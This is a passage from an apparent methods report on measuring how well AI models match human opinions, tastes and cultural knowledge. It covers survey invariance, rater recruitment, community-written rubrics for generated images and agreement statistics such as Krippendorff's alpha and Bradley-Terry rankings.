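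### Disagreement within a country

Researchers who compare a model's answers with a national average treat country as the important division between people. Borah and colleagues tested this with PACT, their benchmark of conflicts between a local norm and a personal preference, such as a guest in Ukraine who would rather leave some food. Changing the country shifted the models' choices by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for changing a character's age and 0.7 for changing gender.

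These figures are not quite comparable, because the first is a spread across many countries and the others are average differences between two groups. The scenarios also differ by country, so they may account for part of the country effect. For example, a model might defer to custom more readily on wearing a hijab in Afghanistan than on tipping in the United States because the customs differ, regardless of what it associates with the two countries.

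People showed a similar pattern when Borah and colleagues recruited 200 participants from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The country where a scenario took place best predicted whether participants chose to follow the norm. The effects of age and gender were small and not statistically significant.

Participants said what they would do in each scenario and what would be socially appropriate. Brazilians and Indians allowed more room for personal preference in their own behaviour than they thought appropriate, while Americans and South Africans allowed less. How well a model appears to match a country could therefore depend on which set of answers a researcher compares it with.

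Participants may have appeared to disagree more about their own country partly because of how Borah and colleagues measured agreement. They used the share who chose the more common option. This share is always at least 67% in a group of three but can be close to 50% in a large group, so differences in group size could explain some of the result. Among the models, Qwen often matched the majority's personal choices but was one of the worst at matching how many people made them.

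Wightman and colleagues found that models' answers were closer to those of richer and better-educated Europeans, and closer to those of Protestants than of Muslims or Orthodox Christians. The gap between the best-matched country, Sweden, and the worst, Bulgaria, was 0.090, while the largest gap between religious groups was 0.051.

Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in how well a model matched individual respondents, depending on the model. Adding 15 social and demographic characteristics raised this to between 28% and 43%, leaving more than half of the variation unexplained for every model. For most models, country explained much less when Wightman and colleagues left out attitudes to public issues and used only 21 questions about personal values, such as how much the respondent resembles a person described in a sentence.

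### When countries use the scale differently

The human scores may not be comparable in the first place. A comparison between countries assumes *measurement invariance*, the condition that a question or scale works the same way in each group. Researchers usually test it with a model in which

answer = τ + λ × attitude + error.

λ is how strongly the answer responds to the underlying attitude, and τ is the level from which answers start. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* distinguishes three levels of invariance. At the *configural* level, the same questions reflect the same attitude in every group. At the *metric* level, λ is also the same in every group, so researchers can compare how attitudes relate to other things, such as age. At the *scalar* level, τ is the same too, and researchers need this to compare the groups' averages safely.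 Some researchers accept a weaker version in which λ and τ are the same across groups for only some of the questions.

Suppose two countries have the same average strength of religious belief, 6, and the same λ, 1. If τ is 0 in the first country and 2 in the second, perhaps because people there feel they ought to sound devout, the average answers will be 6 and 8. A model that answers 8 will seem to match the second country's beliefs, although people in both countries believe equally strongly on average.

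Response styles cause a similar problem. People in one country may choose 1 or 10 to express opinions that people in another express as 3 or 8. The Jensen-Shannon measures would count this as a difference of opinion. A model that avoids extreme answers would also seem closer to the second country, whatever views it expressed.

The evidence on real surveys is mixed. Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Alemán and Woods, which found that value scales from the World Values Survey lacked even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Other researchers found metric invariance for the personal-values questions in the European Social Survey, but that is still not enough for comparing averages. Invariance tests need several questions about the same attitude, so they cannot check a single question on its own, and GlobalOpinionQA scores each question separately.

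A model can match a population's average answers even if its answers to different questions don't correlate as people's do. For example, people who want religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured these correlations across questions from the World Values Survey. In one set-up, a small Mistral model's average answers were about as close to Americans' as one Western country's are to another's. But its pattern of correlations differed from the American pattern by 1.62, while no two of the human populations differed by more than 0.95. Libovický used small models that are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones, but the check is worth repeating.

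Geert Hofstede states on his *Values Survey Module* page that the survey is for comparing matched samples of respondents from at least two societies and is not suitable for comparing individuals. Matched samples resemble each other in respects such as occupation, so that the remaining differences can reflect the society. It is hard to say which Japanese or Egyptian respondents would match a language model.

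### Holding a view and predicting one

Asking a model a survey question directly tests something different from asking it how Russians would answer. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of both Americans and Russians called it unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% when asked directly, and 73.9% when asked how someone from Russia would respond. Its direct answer was more permissive than either population's, while its prediction for Russia greatly overstated disapproval, so correcting one error would not necessarily correct the other.

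In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of asking models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, covering at least 12 countries in seven languages. They measured how much closer each prompt brought a model's answers to the country's than the plain question in English did, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A negative number means the model's answers moved further away.

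| Model | Local language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How do you think someone from… would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three prompts that named the country. Newer models can therefore be steered towards a country, but only modestly. GPT-5.4's average gap fell from 0.343 to 0.270. The predictions were best on religion and weakest on topics such as trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 overestimated trust in India and did not predict the unusually high trust in China.

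The experiment may understate how well the models can predict. Wedgwood and colleagues collected one answer for each combination of question, prompt and country, and compared it with the country's distribution of answers. If a country is split 60/40, even the best single answer leaves a gap of 0.4. Every prompt also told the model to choose the option closest to "your view" if it was unsure, which is confusing when the task is to predict other people's views.

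A fairer test of prediction would be to ask the model what percentage of people chose each answer, but models can fail to give valid answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* reports that on long numerical scales from the World Values Survey, 85% of the distributions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 40% of those from Claude Haiku were invalid. A model may also have memorised the results. Wightman and colleagues consider this likely for the World Values Survey, because researchers have published and discussed its findings for decades. Questions from a survey released after the model was trained would show whether it can predict opinions not reported in its training data.

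Whether a model holds a view is harder to establish. At a minimum, its answer should stay the same when the question is reworded and agree with what the model does elsewhere. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues, who found that the values models expressed when questioned correlated only weakly with their behaviour in situations where those values mattered. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a model favours local workers over immigrants could ask the survey question in several forms, then give the model job applications that differ only in the applicant's nationality. Asking the model to predict what voters in Turkey think about immigrants and jobs would not show whether it favours local workers, and even an accurate prediction would not establish whether the model should adopt the majority's view.

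## Collecting human judgements of taste and cultural fit

Existing opinion surveys do not cover a picture that a model has just made. To learn whether people find it beautiful, or whether the saree in it looks right to people from Kerala, an evaluation designer has to recruit raters, decide what to show them and choose what to ask. These choices can change which model or writer scores higher.

### Experts, general readers and insiders

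Expert and general readers can prefer opposite things. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), AI models and writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitated 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. Readers compared a human passage with an AI passage, both unlabelled, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The 28 expert readers had the same training as the human writers and included some of them, though nobody judged their own work. The 516 general readers had been to college and were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

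| Share choosing the AI passage | Experts, style | General readers, style | Experts, quality | General readers, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model given instructions and examples | 29% | 51% | 27% | 57% |
| Model also trained on the author's complete works | 74% | 80% | 58% | 70% |

The second row gives the paper's own estimates. The first row follows from its odds ratios, which for quality were 0.13 among experts and 1.82 among general readers. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Because readers had to pick one or the other, the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage. The largest ratio, 16.65, therefore corresponds to a preference for AI of about 80%, rather than the 94% it would imply if read as ordinary odds.

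The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the shares are a poor guide to AI writing today. In the first row, experts preferred the human writing while general readers preferred the AI's, which still matters to anyone choosing raters.

The experts agreed with each other more than general readers did, with a kappa for quality of 0.41 compared with 0.08. This is one argument for trusting them, but they may agree because they learned the same taste in similar writing programmes. The experts also tended to reject passages that detection software flagged as AI-written, while general readers did not. Clichés explained about a sixth of that effect. Some experts may have recognised a machine's style and marked it down, and the experiment cannot fully separate this from a judgement of quality.

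Researchers often collect judgements from people who are easy to recruit. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025), more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of generated pictures. College students then rated some of the same pairs, and agreement between the two groups ranged from a kappa of 0.34 to 0.70, depending on the question. This is some evidence that AI researchers don't have wildly unusual taste, but comparing them with students at an American college is not a very demanding test.

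Judging cultural fit usually depends more on familiarity with the culture than on training. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops in which 37 people from Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India discussed generated pictures of their own cultures. One participant could tell that a sari looked northern rather than Marathi. Another objected to a picture of people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, because nobody does that there. Participants thought outsiders would miss such mistakes and might take a stereotype for an accurate picture.

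Coming from the right country did not always give people enough knowledge to judge cultural fit. When the Pakistani group discussed the festival of Nauroz, one person described egg contests and ten days of celebrations in Skardu, while another had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi.

Paid online pools can lack the raters a task needs, because they contain only people who have signed up, can read the task and find the pay worthwhile. A pool that records nationality but not region could supply 50 Indian raters, none of whom knows what a Marathi sari looks like. Picture-rating tasks also tend to exclude blind people, even when the picture shows something many of them use, such as a white cane.

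In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) made the pictures accessible to blind and low-vision participants by describing each one aloud and letting them ask a partner about it. But they held all the workshops in English, and the Indian participants, recruited partly through the researchers' own social networks, were all under 55. An older person from a Kerala village who speaks only Malayalam might know a great deal about sarees but would have had no way to take part.

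### What raters know about the work

Ratings can also depend on who people think made the work. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* and found that people rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school.

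AI labels also lower people's ratings of pictures. In an experiment from *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 people rated 28 images with randomly assigned labels. The average drop was 0.18 points, and it was 0.45 points when people judged how expensive the picture looked.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for crediting very short fiction to AI. Claude wrote two stories of about 200 words, and each participant read one, credited to Claude, to a fictitious human, or to no one. On a seven-point scale, stories credited to Claude averaged 4.52 and those credited to the human averaged 4.72. This gap of about 4% is close to the average drop in the larger project, but the study, with 254 participants, was too small to detect it reliably. However, the stories without an author line scored lowest, at 4.37, which is hard to explain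 as a penalty for AI.

The labels did change how much work people imagined had gone into the story. A typical estimate of the writing time was 148 minutes when the story was credited to a human and 6 minutes when it was credited to Claude. People who imagined more work enjoyed the story more, even among those who knew it was credited to Claude.

Todasco and Cesare excluded 43 of their original 300 participants because these participants could not correctly say who the author was supposed to be. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to measure the effect of a belief about authorship, but it would probably exaggerate the effect of a label in everyday use, where people can overlook the label just as easily.

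People still guess who made a work when its author is hidden. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a public test on the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which 11,123 people tried to say which of 50 pictures a human had made. Of those who judged their own favourite, 76.6% thought a human had made it, while 54.6% of other people thought so about the same pictures. The pattern held for all 50 pictures, 26 of which were AI-generated. AI pictures that the person took for human work made up between 33.5% and 40.8% of favourites across groups with different opinions of AI art, including the group most hostile to it.

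It isn't clear whether people like a picture more because they think a person made it, or think a person made it because they find it moving. Chen and colleagues also looked at a poetry experiment in which people rated the poems before guessing the author. Each extra point on a seven-point scale went with an 11.5-point rise in the chance of guessing "human", so the link does not depend on people guessing first.

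Researchers who want to predict how the public will receive labelled AI pictures should therefore show raters the label. If they want to compare pictures on their looks, they should hide the label and ask raters at the end whether they thought a person or AI made each one. The answers can help show whether a generator scored well just because its pictures look less like AI.

Raters can also lack the knowledge to judge an image. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked six people whether generated images showed the right landmark, artistic style, character or product. They answered "unsure" 63% of the time. When the team placed three reference pictures beside each image, this fell to 2.5%, and agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.47 to 0.57. Agreement rose further, to 0.64, when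 raters could give a degree of similarity instead of a yes or no.

For a landmark, this is an obvious improvement. For a wedding or a style of dress, the references can determine the rating. If all three show brides in red, a rater who doesn't know the culture will probably mark down a bride in white, whatever brides there actually wear.

### Scales, yes-or-no questions and marks on the picture

The simplest question is which picture is better overall, but the answer may miss something the designer cares about. Parthasarathy and colleagues asked about six separate qualities as well as the overall impression. People's overall ratings were strongly related to beauty, style, anatomy and freedom from visual faults, but not to whether the picture contained the objects in the prompt. A generator could therefore get high overall ratings for attractive pictures that leave out objects in the prompt.

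After the designer chooses a quality to measure, raters need a format for reporting it. Eldesokey and colleagues had the same six people use different formats to judge pictures from three generators, with 30 prompts for each kind of judgement. All six had postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning. An *extreme disagreement* means that the highest and lowest scores for a picture differed by at least 40% of the scale, which is two points on a scale from 1 to 5.

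| What raters judged | Format | Krippendorff's alpha | Extreme disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual faults | Scale from 1 to 5 | 0.39 | 62.2% |
| Visual faults | Marking the faults with a brush | 0.82 | 0% |
| Accuracy of written text | Yes or no | 0.63 | 28.75% |
| Accuracy of written text | Rating scale | 0.81 | 18.75% |
| Accuracy of written text | Marking each word | 0.89 | 3.9% |

On the five-point scale, one rater might give a portrait a 2 because they think a six-fingered hand ruins it, while another might give it a 4 because they think the rest is excellent. When raters use the brush to mark flaws instead, both colour in the extra finger. The computer then divides the marked area by the area of the whole picture, so raters no longer have to decide how many points to deduct.

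The fall from 62.2% to 0% overstates the improvement, though. If the same threshold applied to the marked area, an extreme disagreement would require one person to mark at least 40 percentage points more of the picture than another. In the team's later test of four generators, average fault scores were between 0.995 and 0.998 out of 1. This suggests that people usually marked less than 1% of the picture, which would make such a large gap almost impossible.

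The rise in alpha is better evidence, although its margin of error was wide, from 0.56 to 0.89. The area of a fault also doesn't show how serious it is. A misplaced pupil covers very few pixels but can spoil a face, while a large smudge in the sky may bother nobody. The brush is excellent for locating faults, but designers who want to know how much those faults matter still have to ask people.

Marking individual words is easier to defend, because words are natural units. The score is the number of correct words minus the number of gaps containing unwanted text, all divided by the number of words requested. If a sign should read "OPEN 24 HOURS" and the last word is misspelt, the score is 2/3. Under the yes-or-no format, raters would mark the sign wrong, or right if they are lenient, and any disagreement between them counts as extreme because there is no intermediate score.

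### Turning choices into a ranking

Scales have the further difficulty that one person's 4 is another person's 3. Choosing between two pictures avoids this, since raters need only say which they prefer. Designers usually turn the choices into a ranking with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor i a positive strength sᵢ, such that

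P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

Suppose raters prefer generator A to generator B in 75% of pairs, and B to C in two thirds of pairs. Then A is three times as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C. If C's strength is 1, B's is 2 and A's is 6, so the model predicts that A will beat C in 6/7 of pairs, or about 86%, even if no rater has compared the two. Real choices rarely fit exactly, so a computer finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely.

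Chess-style ratings express the same strengths on a different scale, where tripling the strength adds about 191 points. In Maerten and colleagues' study, the original images were rated 57 points higher than the better of the two reworded sets. If the study used the usual chess formula, that lead means people preferred the originals in about 58% of pairs.

The model assumes that each competitor has a single strength, which is the same for all raters. If 90% of one group prefer picture X to picture Y, and 90% of another group of the same size prefer Y, X wins half the time. The two pictures then get equal strengths, as they would if nobody could tell them apart.

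In the literary experiment, the mix of raters can change which passages win. If all 544 of Chakrabarty's readers had judged the same number of pairs, the AI passages written from instructions would have won about 56% of the choices for quality, because only 5% of the readers were experts. With equal numbers of experts and general readers, the AI passages would have won about 42%. They would win a majority whenever experts made fewer than about 24% of the choices. Publishing a separate ranking for each group keeps the mix from affecting the result, but this is possible only if the study recorded each rater's group.

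Asking raters to choose between pictures also takes more work as the number of generators grows. Comparing every pair once takes 45 comparisons for ten generators and 190 for twenty. A ranking also always has a winner, even if every picture is bad. Johnson and colleagues collected 50 generated pictures of the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat from Kerala, and none met their standards, though raters could still have picked a favourite.

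### Rubrics written with a community

To set such a standard, Johnson and colleagues worked with three communities, each of which discussed two objects. Ten blind and low-vision people in the UK discussed the guide cane and an electronic braille notetaker. Participants from Kerala discussed the racing boat and the white and gold Kasavu saree, and participants from Tamil Nadu discussed a board game and a drum.

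In each workshop, participants looked at 10 or 16 pictures of an object, or heard them described, and said whether a company should show each one to the public. The facilitator kept asking why. Participants then listed the features that mattered most. The researchers separated visible features from the reasons people gave for them, and kept five to ten features per object that participants agreed were essential.

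The final rubric for the guide cane has seven yes-or-no criteria. For example, the cane must have a tip at the bottom and must not have a crooked handle or stripes like a candy cane. The rubric also records the reasons for the criteria. A blind person has to be able to use the cane, and nobody should mistake it for a walking stick, which is mostly for sighted people. A picture passes only if it meets every criterion.

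These discussions produced knowledge that GPT-4o lacked. When the researchers asked it to write its own rubrics, they required a red band near the bottom of the cane, which workshop participants said often means that the user is both deaf and blind. The rubrics also required a screen on the braille notetaker. GPT-4o did much better on the saree, so a designer might reasonably start with a model's draft and ask the community what is wrong with it.

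Making the criteria precise was harder. A co-author who had not been to the workshops applied each rubric to the 50 pictures of its object, and the researchers compared the results with those of the rubric's writer. For the guide cane, the two agreed on only 64% of pictures, partly because the co-author took the rule that the cane "must have sections that are a white color" to mean at least two sections, while the writer accepted one. They also differed on when a pattern was too decorative.

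A clearer sentence would fix the first of these problems. The saree rubric's ban on "heavy embellishments" is harder to fix, and the two people agreed on it for only 58% of pictures. Workshop participants had been happy with a decorated gold border but disliked extra decoration on the body of the saree. The rubric's author remembered this, but the co-author had no way of knowing it and rejected any embellishment. A few example pictures would probably have clarified the rule more than another adjective.

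The same two people still agreed on the final verdict for 94% of the sarees, because a saree that fails any criterion fails altogether, and most had other faults. Only six of the 50 passed, so somebody who rejected every picture would have agreed with the rubric's author 88% of the time. For the boat, where nothing passed, agreement was 100%. The guide cane had the lowest agreement partly because 40% of its pictures passed, which left more room to disagree. The next part of the report covers measures of agreement that allow for this.

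The same caution applies to the check against the communities' opinions. The rubrics matched the majority view on 90% of the workshop pictures of assistive devices and 83% of those of Indian objects, but participants had discussed these same pictures while the criteria were being developed. For the drum, the rubric agreed with the majority on 88% of the pictures even though it rejected all 16, including the two that the majority accepted.

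Participants were split on a third of the pictures, and on 63% of the pictures of the board game. Johnson and colleagues dropped features that people argued about, such as red tape on the cane, and acknowledge that this risks favouring the dominant view. It also means a picture can pass the rubric and still annoy a good part of the community.

Rubrics can also give partial credit. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of Indian culture with 2,278 questions in 12 languages, written with 261 experts, including journalists, a Telugu actor and a chess grandmaster. For each question, the experts wrote an ideal answer and a list of things a reply should include or avoid, each worth a set number of points. The score is the share of available points a reply earns, so a reply that meets criteria worth seven points out of ten gets 70%. Under Johnson's rule, the same reply would get zero.

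Partial credit suits an essay question better than a picture of a guide cane. An answer about temple architecture can be useful without being complete, but a picture of a white stick with a tip and a crooked handle doesn't show a guide cane. The weights are also judgements of taste. Other experts reviewed the questions and criteria, but OpenAI gives no figure for how often two experts would have chosen the same criteria or points.

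OpenAI kept only questions that most of its own strongest models at the time had failed to answer acceptably. This leaves room for models to improve, but a score of 40% does not mean that a model gets 60% of ordinary questions about India wrong. OpenAI points out that the filter may also put its own models at a disadvantage against competitors. Because the questions differ between languages, a higher score in Tamil than in Odia does not show that a model is better at Tamil than at Odia.

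### Thick evaluations

Qadri and colleagues doubt that a checklist can cover everything people see in a picture of their culture. They borrow the terms "thin" and "thick" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin evaluation checks whether a picture gives Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower the right shape, while a thick one examines what the picture conveys about Sri Lanka to the people who live there.

Workshop participants judged pictures in five ways. They noticed when details were incorrect and when expected things were missing, such as beaches in pictures of an island. They cared whether details were specific to their own region or group, and whether everything in the scene belonged together. One picture of the Sinhalese new year, for example, had Tamil clothes and lanterns that looked Chinese. Participants also objected to connotations. One in the Pakistani workshop complained that every man in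 the pictures had a beard.

That complaint is hard to capture with any of the formats above, because the stereotype appears only across the whole set of pictures. Plenty of Pakistani men have beards, so each picture could pass a rubric, get a good rating and win its comparisons. The same group argued about whether women in traditional clothes made the country look backward. One participant said the pictures should represent the culture and not a small minority, and another replied that one picture in four could show a modern woman. A designer could turn that suggestion into a criterion, but raters would have to see four pictures at once.

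Other judgements are hard to write down at all. Several participants could tell that a picture was wrong but could explain it only as a "vibe". A rubric cannot include this, but a rater from the right place can still report it. That is a good reason to add an open comment box and a question about the overall impression to any list of criteria.

Discussion changes people's minds, and Qadri and colleagues regard this as a benefit. Participants learned about each other's regions and noticed details they would have missed alone. It is also a risk for anyone who wants to know how opinion is divided, because a confident speaker can make a split look like a consensus. Qadri and colleagues had participants comment on their pictures alone before the workshop. Keeping those comments alongside the judgements from the workshop would let a designer see what the discussion changed.

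A conversation with experts can go further still by explaining why an error matters. Qadri, Mirowski and colleagues (2024), in *Dialogue with the Machine and Dialogue with the Art World*, brought together three artists and three specialists in the art and history of Iran and the wider Islamic world. One artist used image generators to weave protest slogans into pictures of historical carpets and ceramics. The lettering blended in beautifully, but it was gibberish. A rater marking each word would have recorded only that failure. The specialists connected it with a long history of European painters using fake Arabic script as decoration, which is why a spelling mistake that might only be annoying on a shop sign could be insulting on a carpet.

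Six people took several weeks to reach judgements like this, and they produced no number for comparing two generators. A developer with thousands of pictures to check cannot work that way, but it could hold a few such conversations before writing its rubric. The rubric could then treat fake script on a Persian carpet as a more serious fault than a misspelt shop sign.

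## Scoring a model when the raters disagree

Suppose three people from Kerala judge whether a generated picture of a wedding is fit to show the public, and one says no. That person may have clicked without looking. The instructions may have been unclear about whether the picture had to be accurate or only attractive. The picture may be too dark to show the border of the saree. Or the person may have looked carefully, understood the question and disagreed with the others. Better data collection can reduce carelessness, vague instructions and ambiguous items, but a real difference of taste or norm will remain. A score that treats this difference as error will favour models whose outputs don't reflect it.

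### Why raters disagree

The most direct way to detect carelessness is to show raters some items twice, far enough apart that they forget their first answers. If raters contradict their own earlier answers about as often as they contradict one another, the disagreement is mostly noise. If they repeat their own answers but still differ from one another, the disagreement is probably real.

Some studies look for contradictions without asking raters to repeat a comparison. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had ten professional designers compare AI-generated posters, logos and other designs. Designers saw each set of four images two at a time, so they could contradict themselves by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone clicking at random would do this in five out of eight sets. The paper reports no such contradictions in 3,600 sets, so the software may have prevented them.

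Asking raters for their reasons can reveal more about why they disagree. For *TASTE*, an unrelated benchmark with the same name, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals and then discuss their scores in pairs. A language model sorted 129 disagreements from the transcripts by their main cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 5% it was unclear how far a proposal answered the question behind it. Clearer writing and instructions could have prevented many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, where one researcher may eventually turn out to be right. Only 21% came from weighing qualities such as importance and novelty differently, the closest of these causes to a difference of taste.

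Researchers can also check whether the disagreement follows groups. Zhu and colleagues checked indirectly by looking for contradictions in the majority's preferences. A majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if no member of the panel does. Five people voting at random would produce such a cycle in 21% of sets, but the designers' votes produced one in only 6% to 15%, depending on the question. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers had a weak shared taste and a lot of individual variation, but no factions.

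However, this test misses the simplest kind of split. If three designers rank the images one way and two rank them in reverse, the majority preferences always match the ranking of the three, so they never form a cycle. Measuring how often each pair of raters agrees is a better check, because members of a faction should agree with one another much more than with outsiders.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that the disagreement among its readers was real. Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories. In each pair, one story came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering, and the other from a model without that training. The students judged which story was better overall and on each of five qualities, such as empathy and narrative complexity. Two students agreed only 53.9%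 of the time, when chance would give 50%.

One student preferred the reasoning model's story in 48 of 60 pairs (80%), and another did so in only 22 (36.7%). The stories appeared in random order, so a student who clicked carelessly would have ended up near 50%. Reaching 80% by luck is almost impossible. The opposite preference is less certain, because about one in 20 careless students would land at least as far from 50% as 36.7%, and having seven students made it more likely that at least one would.

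The study also found that, for six of the seven students, the overall choice closely followed the choice on at least one of the five qualities, and it interprets this as a sign that each student had a consistent standard. But a student who picked a favourite and then ticked it for every quality would produce the same pattern. The written comments are more convincing, since some students valued a clear narrative and others emotional immediacy. The quality checks covered reading times, a survey, and the effect of leaving out each student. Having the students judge some pairs twice would have been a stronger test.

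### Krippendorff's alpha

Raw agreement can be misleading, because people will sometimes agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For yes-or-no questions with the same number of raters on each item, Dₒ is the share of rater pairs who gave different answers to the same item. Dₑ is the share of mismatches we would expect if we pooled all the answers and drew pairs at random. In this example, three raters judge whether five dinner guests behaved acceptably.

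| Guest | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | No | No | No | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 of 3 |

Four of the 15 pairs disagree, so Dₒ = 4/15 ≈ 0.267. The table contains nine Yes answers and six No answers, so the chance of drawing one of each is

Dₑ = (2 × 9 × 6) / (15 × 14) ≈ 0.514.

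Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.267/0.514 ≈ 0.48, although the raters agreed in 73% of pairs.

The correction matters most when nearly all the answers are the same. Somebody who rejected every picture of the Kasavu saree would have matched the rubric's author 88% of the time, but alpha would have been about −0.05. For the racing boat, where every picture failed, Dₑ is zero and alpha is undefined, so perfect agreement doesn't show whether the two people could tell a good picture from a bad one.

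Alpha also works when different people rate different items. For ratings from 1 to 5, researchers can use a version that counts a 1 against a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 4 against a 5.

A low alpha may be due more to the items than to the raters, and alpha alone doesn't show why raters disagree. In the story study, alpha averaged 0.070. The study took its questions from earlier research, in which many of the stories were by weaker models and the averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.60. With pairs of stronger models, the reliability of a five-person average was only about 0.27. Readers can agree that a clumsy story is worse than a good one but disagree about two competent ones.

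### What averaging does

If individual ratings are noisy, a benchmark designer can average several. For *AUV-BENCH*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 professional designers to rate 1,395 web pages, with three raters for each page. The raters scored eight qualities, such as colour and layout, from 1 to 5. Before starting, they all studied the same 40 examples of what each score should look like.

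Deng and colleagues removed seven designers who had given the same extreme score, either 1 or 5, every time. The designers had submitted about 650 scores each on average, so taste is unlikely to explain the identical scores. But the rule would not have caught someone who always answered 3.

Among the remaining 44, alpha ranged from 0.328 for colour to 0.431 for layout, with an average of 0.368. The *Spearman-Brown formula* estimates how reliable an average of k ratings will be if a single rating has reliability r:

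reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.368 and three raters, the formula gives a reliability of 1.104/1.736 ≈ 0.64. Reaching 0.8, a common target, would take about seven raters, and reaching 0.9 would take 16.

Deng and colleagues report a reliability of 0.637 for the average of three designers, almost exactly the same. They used a different statistic, the intraclass correlation, but the same formula converts its value for one rater into its value for an average, and their single-rater values were nearly identical to the alphas. The match therefore confirms the arithmetic but does not test the formula's assumption that additional raters would resemble the first ones and make independent errors.

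An average rating can be reliable and still match no rater's opinion. Suppose half of all designers love crowded pages and rate them 5, while the other half hate them and rate them 1. Large panels will consistently average close to 3, so a model that predicts 3 will score well, although no designer thinks the pages are mediocre. Adding raters makes the average more stable but doesn't reveal the split, so test developers should publish the individual ratings, or at least their spread.

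### The human ceiling

Researchers often judge a model against how much people agree with one another, and treat that level of agreement as the human ceiling. A model can exceed it without understanding people better than they understand each other.

Suppose 70% of people consider a joke acceptable and 30% don't. Two people chosen at random agree if both accept the joke or both reject it, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A model that always accepts such jokes agrees with a random person 70% of the time, more often than two people agree with each other, because it never gives the minority's answer. If the test treats the majority label as correct, the same model scores 100%.

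This can happen in practice. In the story study, a panel of language models also judged the stories, and it preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs. The students gave the reasoning model's stories only 55.2% of their votes, so a judge that always chose that model would match a random student's overall preference 55.2% of the time. Two students matched each other 51.9% of the time. By this standard, a judge that gives almost the same verdict every time looks slightly better than a human reader.

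Comparing a model with an average or majority of human ratings gives the model another advantage. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026) reports that a model rating scientific figures came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while two people came that close to each other 71.5% of the time. But an average has less noise than a single rating, so it is easier to predict, and the paper warns against reading its results as superhuman ability to check captions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured this advantage by keeping the models' answers fixed and changing only the human reference. Replacing individual answers with the majority vote of three people raised alpha by 0.08 on average.

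A fairer comparison gives the model and a person the same task, such as predicting the average of a panel that excludes that person. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) comes close. Four people labelled 168 generated images, and each person's labels correlated with the average of the other three at between 0.587 and 0.657. The model judge's labels correlated with the average of all four at 0.698. This is reasonable evidence that the judge tracks the group at least as well as a fifth person would, though an average of four is a slightly easier target than an average of three.

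Zhu and colleagues intended to make the same kind of comparison but got the ceiling wrong. They report that one designer agrees with the majority of the other four 74.1% of the time, but their formula is the share of all five votes that went to the winning image, so it counts each designer's own vote. Five people flipping coins would reach about 69% by that formula. Leaving out the designer's own vote and counting ties as half lowers the ceiling to about 60%. Nine existing models and scoring programs all scored below 55%, but a small model trained on the designers' choices scored 61.1%, so it did roughly as well as another designer would, rather than falling 13 points short.

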